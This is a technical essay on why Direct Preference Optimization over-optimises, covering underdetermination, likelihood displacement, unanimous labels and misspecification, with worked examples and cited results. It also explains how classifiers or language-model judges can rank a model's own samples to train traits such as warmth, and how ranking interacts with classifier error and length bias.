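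No real data set comes close to such coverage. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about $10^{235}$ different answers of 50 tokens, and the TL;DR data set has 92,000 pairs. Rafailov and colleagues represent the data as a matrix with a row for each pair and a column for each possible answer. Each row has +1 for the chosen answer, −1 for the rejected answer and 0 everywhere else. Any change in log-probabilities that this matrix maps to zero leaves the gap between the two answers in every pair unchanged, so the loss doesn't change either. The matrix has far more columns than rows, so there are an enormous number of such changes, and some move probability from answers in the data to answers outside it.

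Bad minima exist, but training doesn't necessarily find them. If the policy in the three-answer example stored a separate adjustable score for each answer, the two labels would push equally in opposite directions, and the policy would never move away from the reference model. But a neural network uses the same weights to produce every answer, so a change that affects two answers also affects others.

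To see where the probability goes in a network, Rafailov and colleagues built a toy version of text generation. A small recurrent network makes three successive choices from three options, so it can produce only 27 sequences, few enough to track the probability of each. They fine-tuned it on three of these sequences and then trained it on a single preference pair made from two of them. Under DPO, IPO and SLiC, and with $\beta$ at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, the network shifted a substantial share of its probability to sequences outside the data, mostly to a few of them. The two sequences in the pair could lose much of their probability. The DPO results were noisy. In one run the chosen sequence kept a good deal of its probability, and three repeats gave different outcomes. Rafailov and colleagues interpret this noise as a sign that the loss has many solutions and that chance determines which one a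 run reaches.

The experiment deliberately exaggerates the problem by using only one pair and a tiny network. Pretraining gives a language model a lot of information about which answers make sense, and what it then learns from the pairs often generalises usefully to other answers. Otherwise DPO would never improve a model. Underdetermination explains why the loss doesn't prevent a bad drift, but it doesn't predict which way the model will drift.

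Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, locate the missing restraint by splitting the loss in two. For a single pair with $z = \beta\rho$, the split is

$$-\log\sigma(z) = -\frac{z}{2} + \log\left(e^{z/2} + e^{-z/2}\right)$$

The first term falls as the chosen answer becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely. The second term, the restraint, is smallest at $z = 0$, where the policy has not changed the balance between the two answers. It does not depend on which answer won, so one could compute it for any two answers the model can write. Guo and colleagues show that if the restraint covered all answers, any optimal policy would multiply the probability of every unlabelled answer by the same constant, preferred answers by more than that, and rejected answers by less. Standard DPO computes the restraint only for the labelled pairs,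 so shifting both log-probabilities in a pair by the same amount does not change the loss. Their method, PRO, approximates the full restraint.

Rafailov and colleagues also suggest why a small $\beta$ should make things worse. One can treat the score the policy gives a token as an estimate of how good the answer will be if it continues with that token. The value of a half-finished answer then depends on the estimates for all possible next tokens, including tokens that never follow it in the data. When $\beta$ is small, the highest estimate dominates, so one overestimate of an unseen token is enough to distort the value. Reinforcement learning from fixed data sets has the same problem. This explanation is an interpretation of the DPO loss, and they did not test it separately.

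### The chosen answer can lose probability

Since the loss depends only on the gap, it can fall while both answers become less likely, and this often happens in practice. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls it likelihood displacement when the average log-probability of the chosen answers falls along with the loss. The paper calls the displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

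*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to an imbalance between the two answers. The probability of the chosen answer cannot exceed 1, but the logarithm of the rejected answer's probability can fall without limit. In the paper's example, the reference model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.4 and the rejected answer 0.1. At $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that raises the chosen answer to 0.9 and halves the rejected one to 0.05 has a loss of 0.62. A policy that cuts the chosen answer to 0.04 and the rejected one to one in a million has a lower loss, 0.34, even though 96% of its probability has gone to answers other than these two. The gradient with respect to the rejected answer's probability contains the factor $1/\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$, which grows as that probability shrinks.

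This argument shows that the loss permits displacement, but not that training produces it. The DPO loss has gradients of equal size and opposite sign with respect to the two answers' log-probabilities. If each answer had its own adjustable score, a training step on one pair would always make the chosen answer more likely. A long answer also starts with a tiny probability, so it has plenty of room to rise. The cause must therefore lie partly in the parameters that different answers share.

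Razin and colleagues analyse this for single-token answers. A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state. It scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of the hidden state with that token's learned vector. A DPO step moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. The score of every other token rises or falls depending on how well its vector lines up with this difference.

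Suppose the vectors have a single dimension, which measures how negative a word is, and the model has to learn to prefer "No" (2) to "Never" (3). The difference between their vectors is $2 - 3 = -1$, so training pushes the hidden state towards less negation.

| Token | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 2 | −2 | 85% | 13% |
| Never (rejected) | 3 | −3 | 5% | 0.3% |
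| Yes | −2 | +2 | 10% | 86% |

"No" has gained on "Never", as intended, but the model now mostly answers "Yes". (In a real model the token vectors move too, which works in favour of the chosen token, but not always by enough.)

Razin and colleagues found the same thing in real models. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, fine-tuned each model to give the preferred token, and then ran DPO on one prompt at a time. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability, averaged over ten prompts.

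| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of the chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |

The last row has the steepest fall but is benign. Earlier papers had attributed displacement to long answers, interference between many training examples, or the fine-tuning before DPO. These runs used one prompt and one-token answers, and the results were similar when Razin and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning or replaced DPO with IPO.

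For longer answers, their theory also involves the hidden states along the way. Let $S_w$ be the sum of the hidden states that the model produces while reading the chosen answer, and $S_l$ the same sum for the rejected answer. They define a similarity score, CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity), as

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle S_w, S_l\rangle - \lVert S_w\rVert^2$$

A higher score should mean more displacement. To check, they sorted a general instruction data set by this score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. The chosen answers lost more probability in higher-scoring groups and gained probability in the lowest-scoring ones. An earlier paper had proposed the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other as a warning sign, but this number did not predict displacement. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected answer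 was often longer than the chosen one.

The most worrying result comes from safety training, where Razin and colleagues tried to make two models that already refused most unsafe requests refuse more. They sampled two answers per request from the model itself, and a judge model marked refusals as better than compliance. The refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. For more than 70% of the requests, both sampled answers were refusals, so most of the training lowered the probability of one refusal relative to a similar one. When they trained on only the 5% of pairs that were least similar (adjusted for length), the refusal rate rose. This is good evidence that similar pairs caused the fall, although keeping so few pairs also shortens the training.

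*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that a significant part of the lost probability comes from a few outlier tokens whose likelihood drops sharply, so the fall for a whole answer can overstate the change in most of its text. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* connects displacement to the KL divergence penalty from which DPO derives. This penalty averages the function $f(t) = t\log t$ over answers from the reference model, where $t$ is an answer's new probability divided by its old one. The function is lowest at $t \approx 0.37$, not at $t = 1$, so for a single answer the penalty keeps falling until the answer has lost almost two thirds of its probability. The paper's theory suggests that penalties with a minimum closer to 1 are less prone to displacement.

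The chosen answers' probability can also fall while the model's answers improve, as happened in the summarisation runs of Rafailov and colleagues. Some loss is unavoidable when both answers in a pair are samples from the reference model. The average log-ratio over such samples turns negative as soon as the policy changes, so the chosen answers can gain only if the rejected ones lose more. Razin and colleagues accept that displacement may often be benign in general instruction training, where DPO has a good record. An open-ended request has many good answers, so probability lost by one can easily move to another. Displacement is more likely to do harm in mathematics. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several papers in which DPO made models worse at maths and reasoning, and points out that only a few of the possible answers to such problems are correct.

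### Labels that always point one way

The single-vote example, in which 80% of people would prefer answer A but the data hold one vote for it, is a case of a more general problem with $\beta$. If a share $p$ of the labels for a pair favour one answer, the DPO loss is lowest at

$$\rho = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

| Share of labels for the winner | Optimal gap at $\beta = 1$ | Optimal gap at $\beta = 0.1$ |
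|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.4 | 14 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 46 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite |

When the labels disagree, $\beta$ sets the size of the gap. Once they are unanimous, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so no finite gap minimises it, however large $\beta$ is. The split by Guo and colleagues shows the same thing. A unanimous label pulls the gap wider with a constant slope of one half, while the slope of the restraint approaches one half but never reaches it, so the pull is always stronger than the restraint.

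Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed this with three answers and three labels that put them in a consistent order. After 18,000 training steps, DPO gave the top answer nearly all the probability at every value of $\beta$ they tried, whereas IPO stayed close to the reference model when the regularisation was strong. They also warn that DPO drives the probability of an answer towards zero if it never wins a comparison. Such answers are common in practice, because a rejected answer often appears in just one pair.

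A reward model trained on the same labels would also need infinite rewards to fit them perfectly. In practice trainers regularise the reward model, so it underfits and its rewards stay finite, which allows the KL penalty to balance them. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think this underfitting is an important reason why RLHF is more robust than the theory suggests. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit, so it lacks this protection.

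However, the argument describes the end point of training, and real runs stop long before then. The gradient from a pair scales with $\sigma(-z)$, which is 0.5 at the start, 0.05 at $z = 3$ and 0.007 at $z = 5$. Raising $z$ from 5 to 10 takes roughly 150 times as many steps as reaching 5 did. In the summarisation runs of Rafailov and colleagues, $\beta$ clearly affected how far the policy moved, and quality often began to fall well before the end of the first epoch.

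SLiC over-optimised about as much as DPO without rewarding an unbounded gap, so a bounded gap can't be the whole reason that IPO did better. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that IPO keeps the ratio of the two answers' probabilities near its starting value without doing the same for either probability. That fits the tree experiment, in which IPO, too, moved probability to unseen sequences.

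Unanimous labels are probably a bigger problem when a model does the ranking. People disagree, so collecting more votes gives a better estimate of the share who prefer each output. A ranker that compares two fixed scores picks the same output every time, even if the scores are nearly equal, so repeating the comparison doesn't show how close they were.

### The policy may be unable to express the true reward

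The derivation of DPO assumes that the policy can take the form of any probability distribution over answers. A real model has a limited number of parameters, and its implicit rewards can take only the forms that those parameters allow. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, ask what DPO does when the true reward is not among them. They assume unlimited labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and a training procedure that finds the lowest possible loss. DPO then chooses the implicit reward $\hat r$ that minimises

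$$\sum_{\text{pairs } (a,b)} n_{ab}\; d\big(p^*_{ab}\,\|\,\hat p_{ab}\big)$$

Here $n_{ab}$ is the number of comparisons between answers $a$ and $b$ in the data, $p^*_{ab}$ is the true probability that $a$ beats $b$, $\hat p_{ab}$ is that probability under the implicit reward, and $d$ is the KL divergence between the two. DPO projects the true reward onto the set of rewards that the policy can express. If the true reward lies in that set, DPO recovers it regardless of the counts. If it lies outside, the policy cannot match every comparison, and the most frequent comparisons have the most influence on the result.

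In their example, three answers have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter $t$, and its probabilities are proportional to $(e^t, e^{-t}, 1)$. It starts at $t = 0$, where each answer has a probability of one third and the mean reward is 2. Increasing $t$ makes the first answer more likely, but it also makes the second, which is the best, less likely.

Now suppose that nearly all the data compare the first answer with the third. The first is better by 1, and the labels correctly reflect this. The implicit reward gap between these two answers is $\beta\log(e^t/1) = \beta t$, so DPO sets $\beta t = 1$. With $\beta = 2$, this gives $t = 0.5$.

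| | Answer 1 (reward 2) | Answer 2 (reward 3) | Answer 3 (reward 1) | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| After DPO | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 1.88 |

The policy has learned the comparison perfectly but is worse than before. It now favours the second-best answer, and the best one has lost almost half its probability. This goes beyond likelihood displacement because a worse answer has also gained probability.

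The outcome depends heavily on which comparisons the data happen to contain. The same calculation with other data sets gives the following results.

| What the data mostly compare | $t$ | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answers 1 and 3 | 0.5 | 1.88 |
| Answers 1 and 2 | −0.25 | 2.09 |
| Answers 2 and 3 | −1 | 2.42 |
| All three pairs equally | −0.21 | 2.08 |

Two-stage RLHF with the same policy and an accurate reward model would settle at $t = -0.33$, with a mean reward of 2.13. The third data set yields a higher mean reward, but only because it takes the policy much further from the reference model than is optimal for $\beta = 2$. In general, exact RLHF with the true reward can never reduce the mean reward below the reference model's, because the reference model is one of the available policies and has a KL penalty of zero.

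That comparison makes RLHF look a little better than it is, because a real reward model also has limited capacity and learns from the same pairs with the same loss, so it can distort the reward in a similar way. The example is also extreme, since its policy has only one parameter. A language model has billions, though still far fewer than it has possible answers. Gopalan and colleagues derive their general results for large $\beta$, where the policy stays close to the reference model and a linear approximation works well, but the over-optimisation in the experiments was worst at small $\beta$. In this example the mean reward drops below 2 for any positive $t$, so the failure doesn't depend on the approximation, but it is little evidence of how often such failures happen in language models.

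In experiments on models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, AuxDPO, a version of DPO with extra variables to absorb what the policy can't express, generally did better than ordinary DPO. This suggests that misspecification contributes to DPO's trouble, but the extra variables might help for other reasons, so the experiments don't show how much it contributes.

Misspecification is also a less natural explanation for the shape of the curves. In the example, quality falls from the first step, but in most real runs it rises first. A policy could produce the usual curve if the changes it learned early helped with most answers and the later ones forced trade-offs like the one between answers 1 and 2. However, Gopalan and colleagues study only the end of training, not how the policy gets there.

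### Which mechanisms need ranker error?

None of the four causes strictly requires ranker error. Misspecification is the clearest case, since Gopalan and colleagues assume unlimited, perfect labels. Likelihood displacement also occurred without ranker error in the refusal experiment, where the labels favoured refusals, as the trainers wanted, but the refusal rate still fell. A reward model had ordered the pairs in which both answers were of the same type, but Razin and colleagues got similar results when they ordered those pairs at random. Underdetermination comes from the answers that nobody compared, and the IPO example shows that it remains even when the only label is correct.

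Harm from near-certain labels comes closest to depending on a mistake in the labels. If 80% of people prefer one answer but the label records the preference as unanimous, it identifies the preferred answer correctly but overstates how many people prefer it. If people really are unanimous, making the rejected answer very unlikely does no harm in itself, although the changes to the network may still damage other answers.

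A more accurate ranker would therefore not be enough to prevent over-optimisation. Ranking errors are a separate problem, because a mislabelled pair pushes the policy towards the worse answer. Since the policy uses the same parameters for all answers, a wrong label can also affect answers outside the pair, just as a correct one can.

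## How is a classifier used to rank a model's own outputs and train a trait?

Suppose a trainer wants a chatbot to be warmer and has a trait classifier that scores the warmth of a text. The trainer can turn those scores into preference pairs made from the chatbot's own answers, and then run DPO on the pairs:

1. Write prompts that a warm model and a cold model would answer differently.
2. Sample $n$ answers to each prompt from the current model.
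3. Score every answer with the classifier.
4. Mark the highest-scoring answer as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected.
5. Discard unhelpful pairs, such as those with nearly equal scores or very different lengths.
6. Train the model on the remaining pairs with DPO.
7. Measure the trait and the general quality of the answers on new prompts.

Here is an invented example with four answers to "I failed my driving test again."

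| Answer | Warmth score |
|---|---|
| Oh no! I'm so sorry!! You've got this! | 0.94 |
| That must be frustrating after so much practice. What went wrong? | 0.81 |
| Sorry to hear that. You can rebook after ten working days. | 0.55 |
| You can book another test after ten working days. | 0.12 |

The first answer becomes the chosen one, the last becomes the rejected one, and the middle two are discarded. The chosen and rejected answers differ in warmth, but also in exclamation marks and in whether they contain any information. The DPO loss does not include the reason the first answer ranked highest, so training can reinforce any of these differences. Many readers would also find the second-ranked answer warmer than the first.

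### The choices at each step

The prompts have to allow answers to differ in the trait being trained. Four answers to a request for a sorting function may hardly differ in warmth, in which case their ranking would be mostly noise. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) wrote several prompts by hand for each aspect of a persona and used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to generate more like them. Adding these to a general set of prompts greatly reduced the data they needed.

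Selection strength depends mostly on the number of samples per prompt. If the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution, the expected gap between the top and bottom answers is 1.13 standard deviations for two samples, 2.06 for four, 2.85 for eight and 3.53 for sixteen. Each doubling takes twice as much compute and widens the gap by a little less than the one before. The sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, changes the standard deviation of the scores. Answers are nearly identical at a low temperature, and some are incoherent at a high one. If the incoherent answers rank lowest, the model learns to avoid incoherence more than coldness.

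Most classifiers output a probability, and differences near 0 and 1 are hard to see on that scale. Scores of 0.98 and 0.998 look close, but their odds differ about tenfold. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) therefore converts a classifier's probability $s$ into a reward, $r = \log\frac{s}{1-s}$, and uses the Bradley-Terry formula to calculate how often one answer should beat another. In the driving-test example, the first answer would beat the second 79% of the time. Labels drawn at random with these probabilities would preserve some information about how close two answers were, which a fixed ranking loses.

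A minimum score gap removes pairs whose order could be due to chance. A minimum score for the chosen answer removes prompts on which every sample was poor. Without it, if all four answers to a prompt were cold, DPO would train the model towards the least cold one. *Introspection Adapters* (2026), which trains models to report behaviours they have learned, uses both filters, with a minimum score of 7 and a minimum gap of 2. Removing pairs of near-identical answers also helps, since Razin and colleagues found that DPO on very similar answers can lower the probability of both.

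Length needs its own filter because classifiers and judges often favour longer text. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) describe one in *LLM-jp-4*, a report on a family of Japanese language models. They discard a pair if one answer has more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. This limits length bias but doesn't remove it. If the chosen answer were 1.4 times as long as the rejected one in every pair, all the pairs would pass and length would still predict the winner perfectly. Filters also change the mix of prompts. Requiring a large score gap between the two answers favours prompts on which the classifier's scores vary a lot, and some of that variation may come from a quirk of the classifier.

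The main setting in the DPO step is $\beta$, which is commonly 0.1. Some trainers add a term that rewards a high probability for the chosen answer. *ACTOR* (2026), a paper on role-playing fictional characters, adds this term because the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected answers.

For the final measurement, the trainer needs a judge other than the classifier that ranked the answers.

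### Large models as rankers

In the best-known account of training traits by ranking, the model ranks its own responses, without a small classifier. According to *Claude's Character* (2024), Anthropic staff listed traits they wanted in the Claude 3 models, such as curiosity and open-mindedness. Claude generated user messages relevant to each trait, wrote several responses to each message with the traits in view, and ranked the responses by how well they fitted its character. Anthropic then trained a preference model, also called a reward model, on the rankings, which makes the method closer to RLHF than to DPO. In *Crafting Model Character and Products*, Lambert quotes Anthropic's Amanda Askell describing the same steps as a variant of Constitutional AI, in which a model judges its own answers against written principles.

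This kind of ranker works from a description of the trait and needs no labelled examples. But the same model writes and ranks the answers, so if it misinterprets a trait, the ranking is unlikely to correct the mistake. Anthropic used no human preference data, though its researchers closely checked how each trait changed the model's behaviour.

Liu and colleagues follow the sample, rank and train procedure almost exactly, but for general helpfulness and safety instead of a character trait. Their model writes four answers to each prompt at temperature 1.0. A much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, scores the answers from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, or from 1 to 5 on safety prompts. To pass the helpfulness filter, the best answer must score above 6 and beat the worst by at least 2 points. About 155,000 pairs passed the filters for the 8-billion-parameter model, which then trained on them for two epochs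 with $\beta$ at 0.5. The evaluation compares the finished models with earlier and competing ones, so it doesn't isolate what the ranking contributed.

Rating answers on a scale of whole numbers produces many ties. Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *IPO*, avoid them by asking the model whether an answer is suitable and computing a score from the probabilities of its next word:

$$s = \frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes}) + p(\text{No})}$$

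The method is called Implicit Preference Optimization. It ranks answers and is unrelated to Identity Preference Optimization, a squared loss with the same abbreviation. On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known winners, Mistral-7B-Instruct gave the better answer a higher score 78% of the time using the "Yes" method. When the same model rated answers from 1 to 5, it did so only 17% of the time, in large part because it often gave both answers the same rating. The "Yes" method was right only 61% of the time on the chat questions, which are the closest to character traits.

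Garg and colleagues then sampled four answers to each of 4,000 prompts and ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt. Mistral's average over five benchmarks rose from 50.8 to 54.4. (The paper gives the starting average as 53.5, but the five scores it lists average 50.8.) When a reward model with 8 billion parameters ranked the answers instead, the average was 53.1. Each figure comes from a single run with 500 questions per benchmark, so the 1.3-point difference is too small to show that either ranker was better.

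The closest published match for a personality trait comes from Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026), in *FATE-5*. Their target is a profile of five numbers from 0 to 100, one for each of the Big Five personality traits, such as extraversion. In the first stage, a small network turns the profile into a learned prompt that makes the language model express it, but the dialogue becomes less natural. The second stage uses ranking and DPO to repair this. The model writes five candidates, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge rates the naturalness of each one and estimates the personality it expresses. The score is

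$$r = \text{naturalness} - \lambda \times \text{distance from the target profile}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, as in their experiments, a candidate with a naturalness of 70 and a distance of 20 scores 50, so it ranks below one with a naturalness of 62 and a distance of 5, which scores 57. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring candidates form the pair. The ranking here mainly preserves a trait that the first stage has already trained. Three other language models and 59 human raters judged the results, so the evaluation did not depend on the judge used to make the pairs.

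### Pairs without a ranker

Ranking can only pick from what the model already writes. If none of the samples is sarcastic, no choice of $n$ or filter will produce a sarcastic answer to train on. Trainers who want a large change in character therefore often skip ranking and deliberately produce two answers that differ in the trait.

Maiya and colleagues describe each of 11 personas, including a sarcastic and a loving one, in about ten first-person statements. A larger teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers every prompt with these statements in its instructions, and its answer is always the chosen one. The student, a model of 4 to 8 billion parameters, answers without the statements, and its answer is the rejected one. Maiya and colleagues train the student on these pairs using DPO at $\beta = 0.1$, with a KL penalty and a small term that rewards a higher probability for the chosen answer. In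 a later introspection stage, the student writes about its own character and holds conversations with itself, and they fine-tune it on 12,000 of the resulting transcripts.

These pairs contain no ranking errors. But the teacher and the student differ in more than persona, so DPO can also move the student towards the teacher's general style. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reduces this problem by having one model, Gemini 3 Pro, write both the high-trait and the low-trait answers, though neither answer then comes from the model being trained.

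Other researchers make only the rejected answer artificial. *ACTOR* pairs a character's actions in the source text with invented, out-of-character actions of the same length and format. *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026) removes a character's typical vocabulary from the prompt and uses the blander output as the rejected answer. This keeps the meaning similar and makes style the main difference, but it defines style largely by vocabulary, so a trait such as patience would be hard to remove in the same way.

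### Why use a small classifier?

The most obvious reason to use a small classifier instead of a large judge is speed. Liu and colleagues used a small classifier to select training data, though not to rank answers. They had a 32-billion-parameter model rate the educational value of 450,000 web pages, trained a BERT-based classifier on the ratings (BERT is a small network for analysing text), and ran it on 24.5 billion pages. This took 128 GPUs about a day and a half, or roughly 1,500 pages per second on each GPU. At that speed, one GPU could score eight answers to each of 100,000 prompts in about nine minutes. Generating the answers would take far longer, so switching to a small classifier reduces the total time by less than the scoring speed suggests.

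A classifier is also useful when a trait is easier to recognise than to describe. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale*, studied how people explain events. Someone who fails an exam might blame their own lack of talent or an unusually hard exam, and psychologists associate a habit of blaming lack of talent with depression. The table shows how accurately different models identified these styles.

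| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| BERT, trained on labelled examples | 97.3% |
| Word and phrase counts with logistic regression, trained on the same examples | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o, with three examples in the prompt | 93.5% |
| GPT-4o, with no examples | 78.3% |

BERT, with 110 million parameters, beat GPT-4o at classifying attributional style. But Zhou and colleagues used a large language model to score the candidates when they trained models with DPO to rewrite explanations in a healthier style. They also wanted the rewrites to be coherent, constructive and free of catastrophising, which a classifier of attributional style doesn't measure. If candidates are ranked only by a trait score, training can make their other qualities worse.

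The large evaluator could have had weaknesses of its own, so Zhou and colleagues tested the result with measures that didn't use the evaluator's scoring criteria. The density of absolutist words, a sign of unhealthy thinking, fell by half. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs, a human expert preferred the DPO model's version in 84.

PairRM, a small general-purpose ranker from *LLM-Blender* (2023), takes a prompt and two candidate answers together and scores each answer. The difference between the scores shows which answer it ranks higher and by how much. Comparing answers side by side makes small differences easier to detect, but ranking $n$ answers this way takes $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons, which is 6 for four answers and 28 for eight. PairRM was trained to predict overall quality, so using it to train warmth would require retraining it on pairs labelled for warmth.

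### What a small classifier may have learned

Word and phrase counts alone scored 91.3%, so vocabulary is enough to identify most of the styles in that data set, and a classifier can score well by learning typical phrases. The 97.3% doesn't show whether BERT learned more than a better list of phrases. A language model generated the explanations in both the training and the test data, so any stock phrases it used would have appeared in both.

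Classifiers for traits also tend to learn from narrow data. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing empathy evaluators mostly come from single data sets and are sensitive to their topics, formats and rating scales. *Echo-N1* (2025) shows how much a change of text can matter by testing empathy judges first on dialogues labelled by the same people who labelled the training data, and then on answers written by another language model, Kimi-K2.

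| Judge | Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy on Kimi-K2's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, without empathy training | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| 8B judge trained on empathy | 83.2% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, without empathy training | 77.7% | 56.6% |
| 32B judge trained on empathy | 93.3% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.8% | 92.0% |

The trained 32B judge beat Gemini on familiar data but did far worse on the new answers, where the trained 8B judge was close to guessing. Training can't be the whole cause, because the ordinary Qwen3 models also dropped sharply. All of these models are much larger than BERT. The result on familiar data didn't reveal the problem, and a trainer who uses a classifier to rank a policy's own answers can't rely on such a result either, unless the classifier's training data included similar text.

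### How often has this been done?

Very few published experiments use a small classifier to rank a model's own outputs and train a trait. The clear cases concern sentiment and toxicity, and no case seems to be well documented for a personality trait such as warmth. Lambert calls character training "largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid 2026", so companies may well use the method without publishing the details.

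Researchers more often use small models to measure a trait after training. Maiya and colleagues trained ModernBERT, a recent successor to BERT, to recognise their 11 personas, and used it to check whether models stayed in character when told to stop role-playing. *BIG5-CHAT* (2024) used a similar classifier, based on RoBERTa, to test for Big Five traits in the outputs of trained models. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) used GPT-2, a small language model, to score warmth by comparing how probable a text is after phrases such as "My friend said" with how probable it is after phrases such as "The stranger said". Any of these scorers could rank samples for DPO, but their mistakes would matter more there than in measurement.

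Some projects do train on trait scores, but with reinforcement learning. *PERM* (2026) combines three empathy scores from judge models into one reward, using a harmonic mean so that any one low score pulls the reward down. Shi and colleagues also trained models with a reward for empathy, along with terms for length and response quality.

The sentiment experiment in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* comes closest to the procedure described at the start of this section. Two models, with 125 million and 7 billion parameters, completed film reviews, and a RoBERTa sentiment classifier supplied the preferences between pairs of completions. Because the experiment tested training algorithms, it treated the classifier's scores as the truth, so a completion that the classifier mistakenly scored highly would have counted as a success.

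## In theory, does ranking amplify the classifier's errors?

Ranking could amplify the classifier's errors in three ways. It could put more pairs in the wrong order, make error a larger share of the score gap between the chosen and rejected answers, or leave the trained model with more of some feature that the classifier wrongly rewards, such as length. These effects can move in opposite directions as the number of samples per prompt, $n$, grows. If the errors are well behaved, ranking more samples puts fewer pairs in the wrong order and leaves error's share of the gap unchanged, but it widens the difference between chosen and rejected answers in any feature the classifier wrongly rewards.

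The calculations below pair the top scorer of $n$ answers with the bottom one. The numbers are invented unless a source is named.

### Random error

If the score again equals true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the classifier orders two random answers wrongly 25% of the time. The general formula for this error rate is $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between score and quality, here 0.71. For comparison, the ranker that Zhao and colleagues trained disagreed with people on 27% of pairs.

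With five answers per prompt, the comparison is between only the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* shows that the largest of five normal draws lies on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The scores here have a standard deviation of $\sqrt 2$, so the top and bottom scores are on average $2 \times 1.16 \times \sqrt 2 = 3.29$ apart. Quality and error have equal variances, so on average each contributes half of that gap, or 1.64. For a pair with the average score gap, the true quality gap varies around 1.64 with a standard deviation of 1, so the classifier ranks the worse answer higher about 5% of the time. The error rate over all prompts is about 8%, because some prompts yield five similar scores, which are easier to misorder.

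| Answers per prompt | Average score gap | Part due to quality | Part due to error | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 25% |
| 5 | 3.29 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 8% |
| 16 | 4.99 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 1% |
| 200 | 7.77 | 3.88 | 3.88 | under 0.1% |

So stronger selection makes the labels much more accurate. Error still accounts for half the gap at every $n$, and the differences in error and in quality both grow with $n$. Error's share depends only on the two variances. If the error had twice the standard deviation of quality, it would make up 80% of the gap at every $n$, and 22% of the pairs would be in the wrong order at $n = 5$.

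*West-of-N* (2024) gives a guarantee that doesn't need normal distributions. Suppose a ranker estimates the probability that one answer beats another, and its estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the truth for every possible pair. As $n$ grows, the top and bottom answers are then in the right order with a probability of at least $1 - 2\epsilon$. The proof also assumes that the prompt has some pair of answers whose true preference is certain. The error bound is demanding because it must hold for every possible pair. A validation set measures average error, and a classifier with a low average can still be badly wrong about a few unusual answers. If it overrates them, they end up at the top of the ranking.

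### Error tied to a feature

Now let the classifier's only fault be a liking for length:

$$\text{score} = \text{quality} + 0.5 \times \text{length}$$

Quality and length are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1. The score then has a variance of 1.25, and each extra point of score comes with 0.4 standard deviations of extra length on average.

| Answers per prompt | Extra length of the chosen answer (standard deviations) | Pairs in which the chosen answer is longer | Pairs in the wrong order |
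|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 65% | 15% |
| 5 | 1.0 | 78% | 1% |
| 16 | 1.6 | 89% | under 0.1% |
| 200 | 2.5 | 97% | under 0.1% |

At $n = 5$, this classifier puts the better answer first 99% of the time. But the chosen answer is also the longer one in 78% of the pairs, so training on them is likely to make the policy write longer answers. An audit that checked only whether the chosen answers were better would miss this bias toward length.

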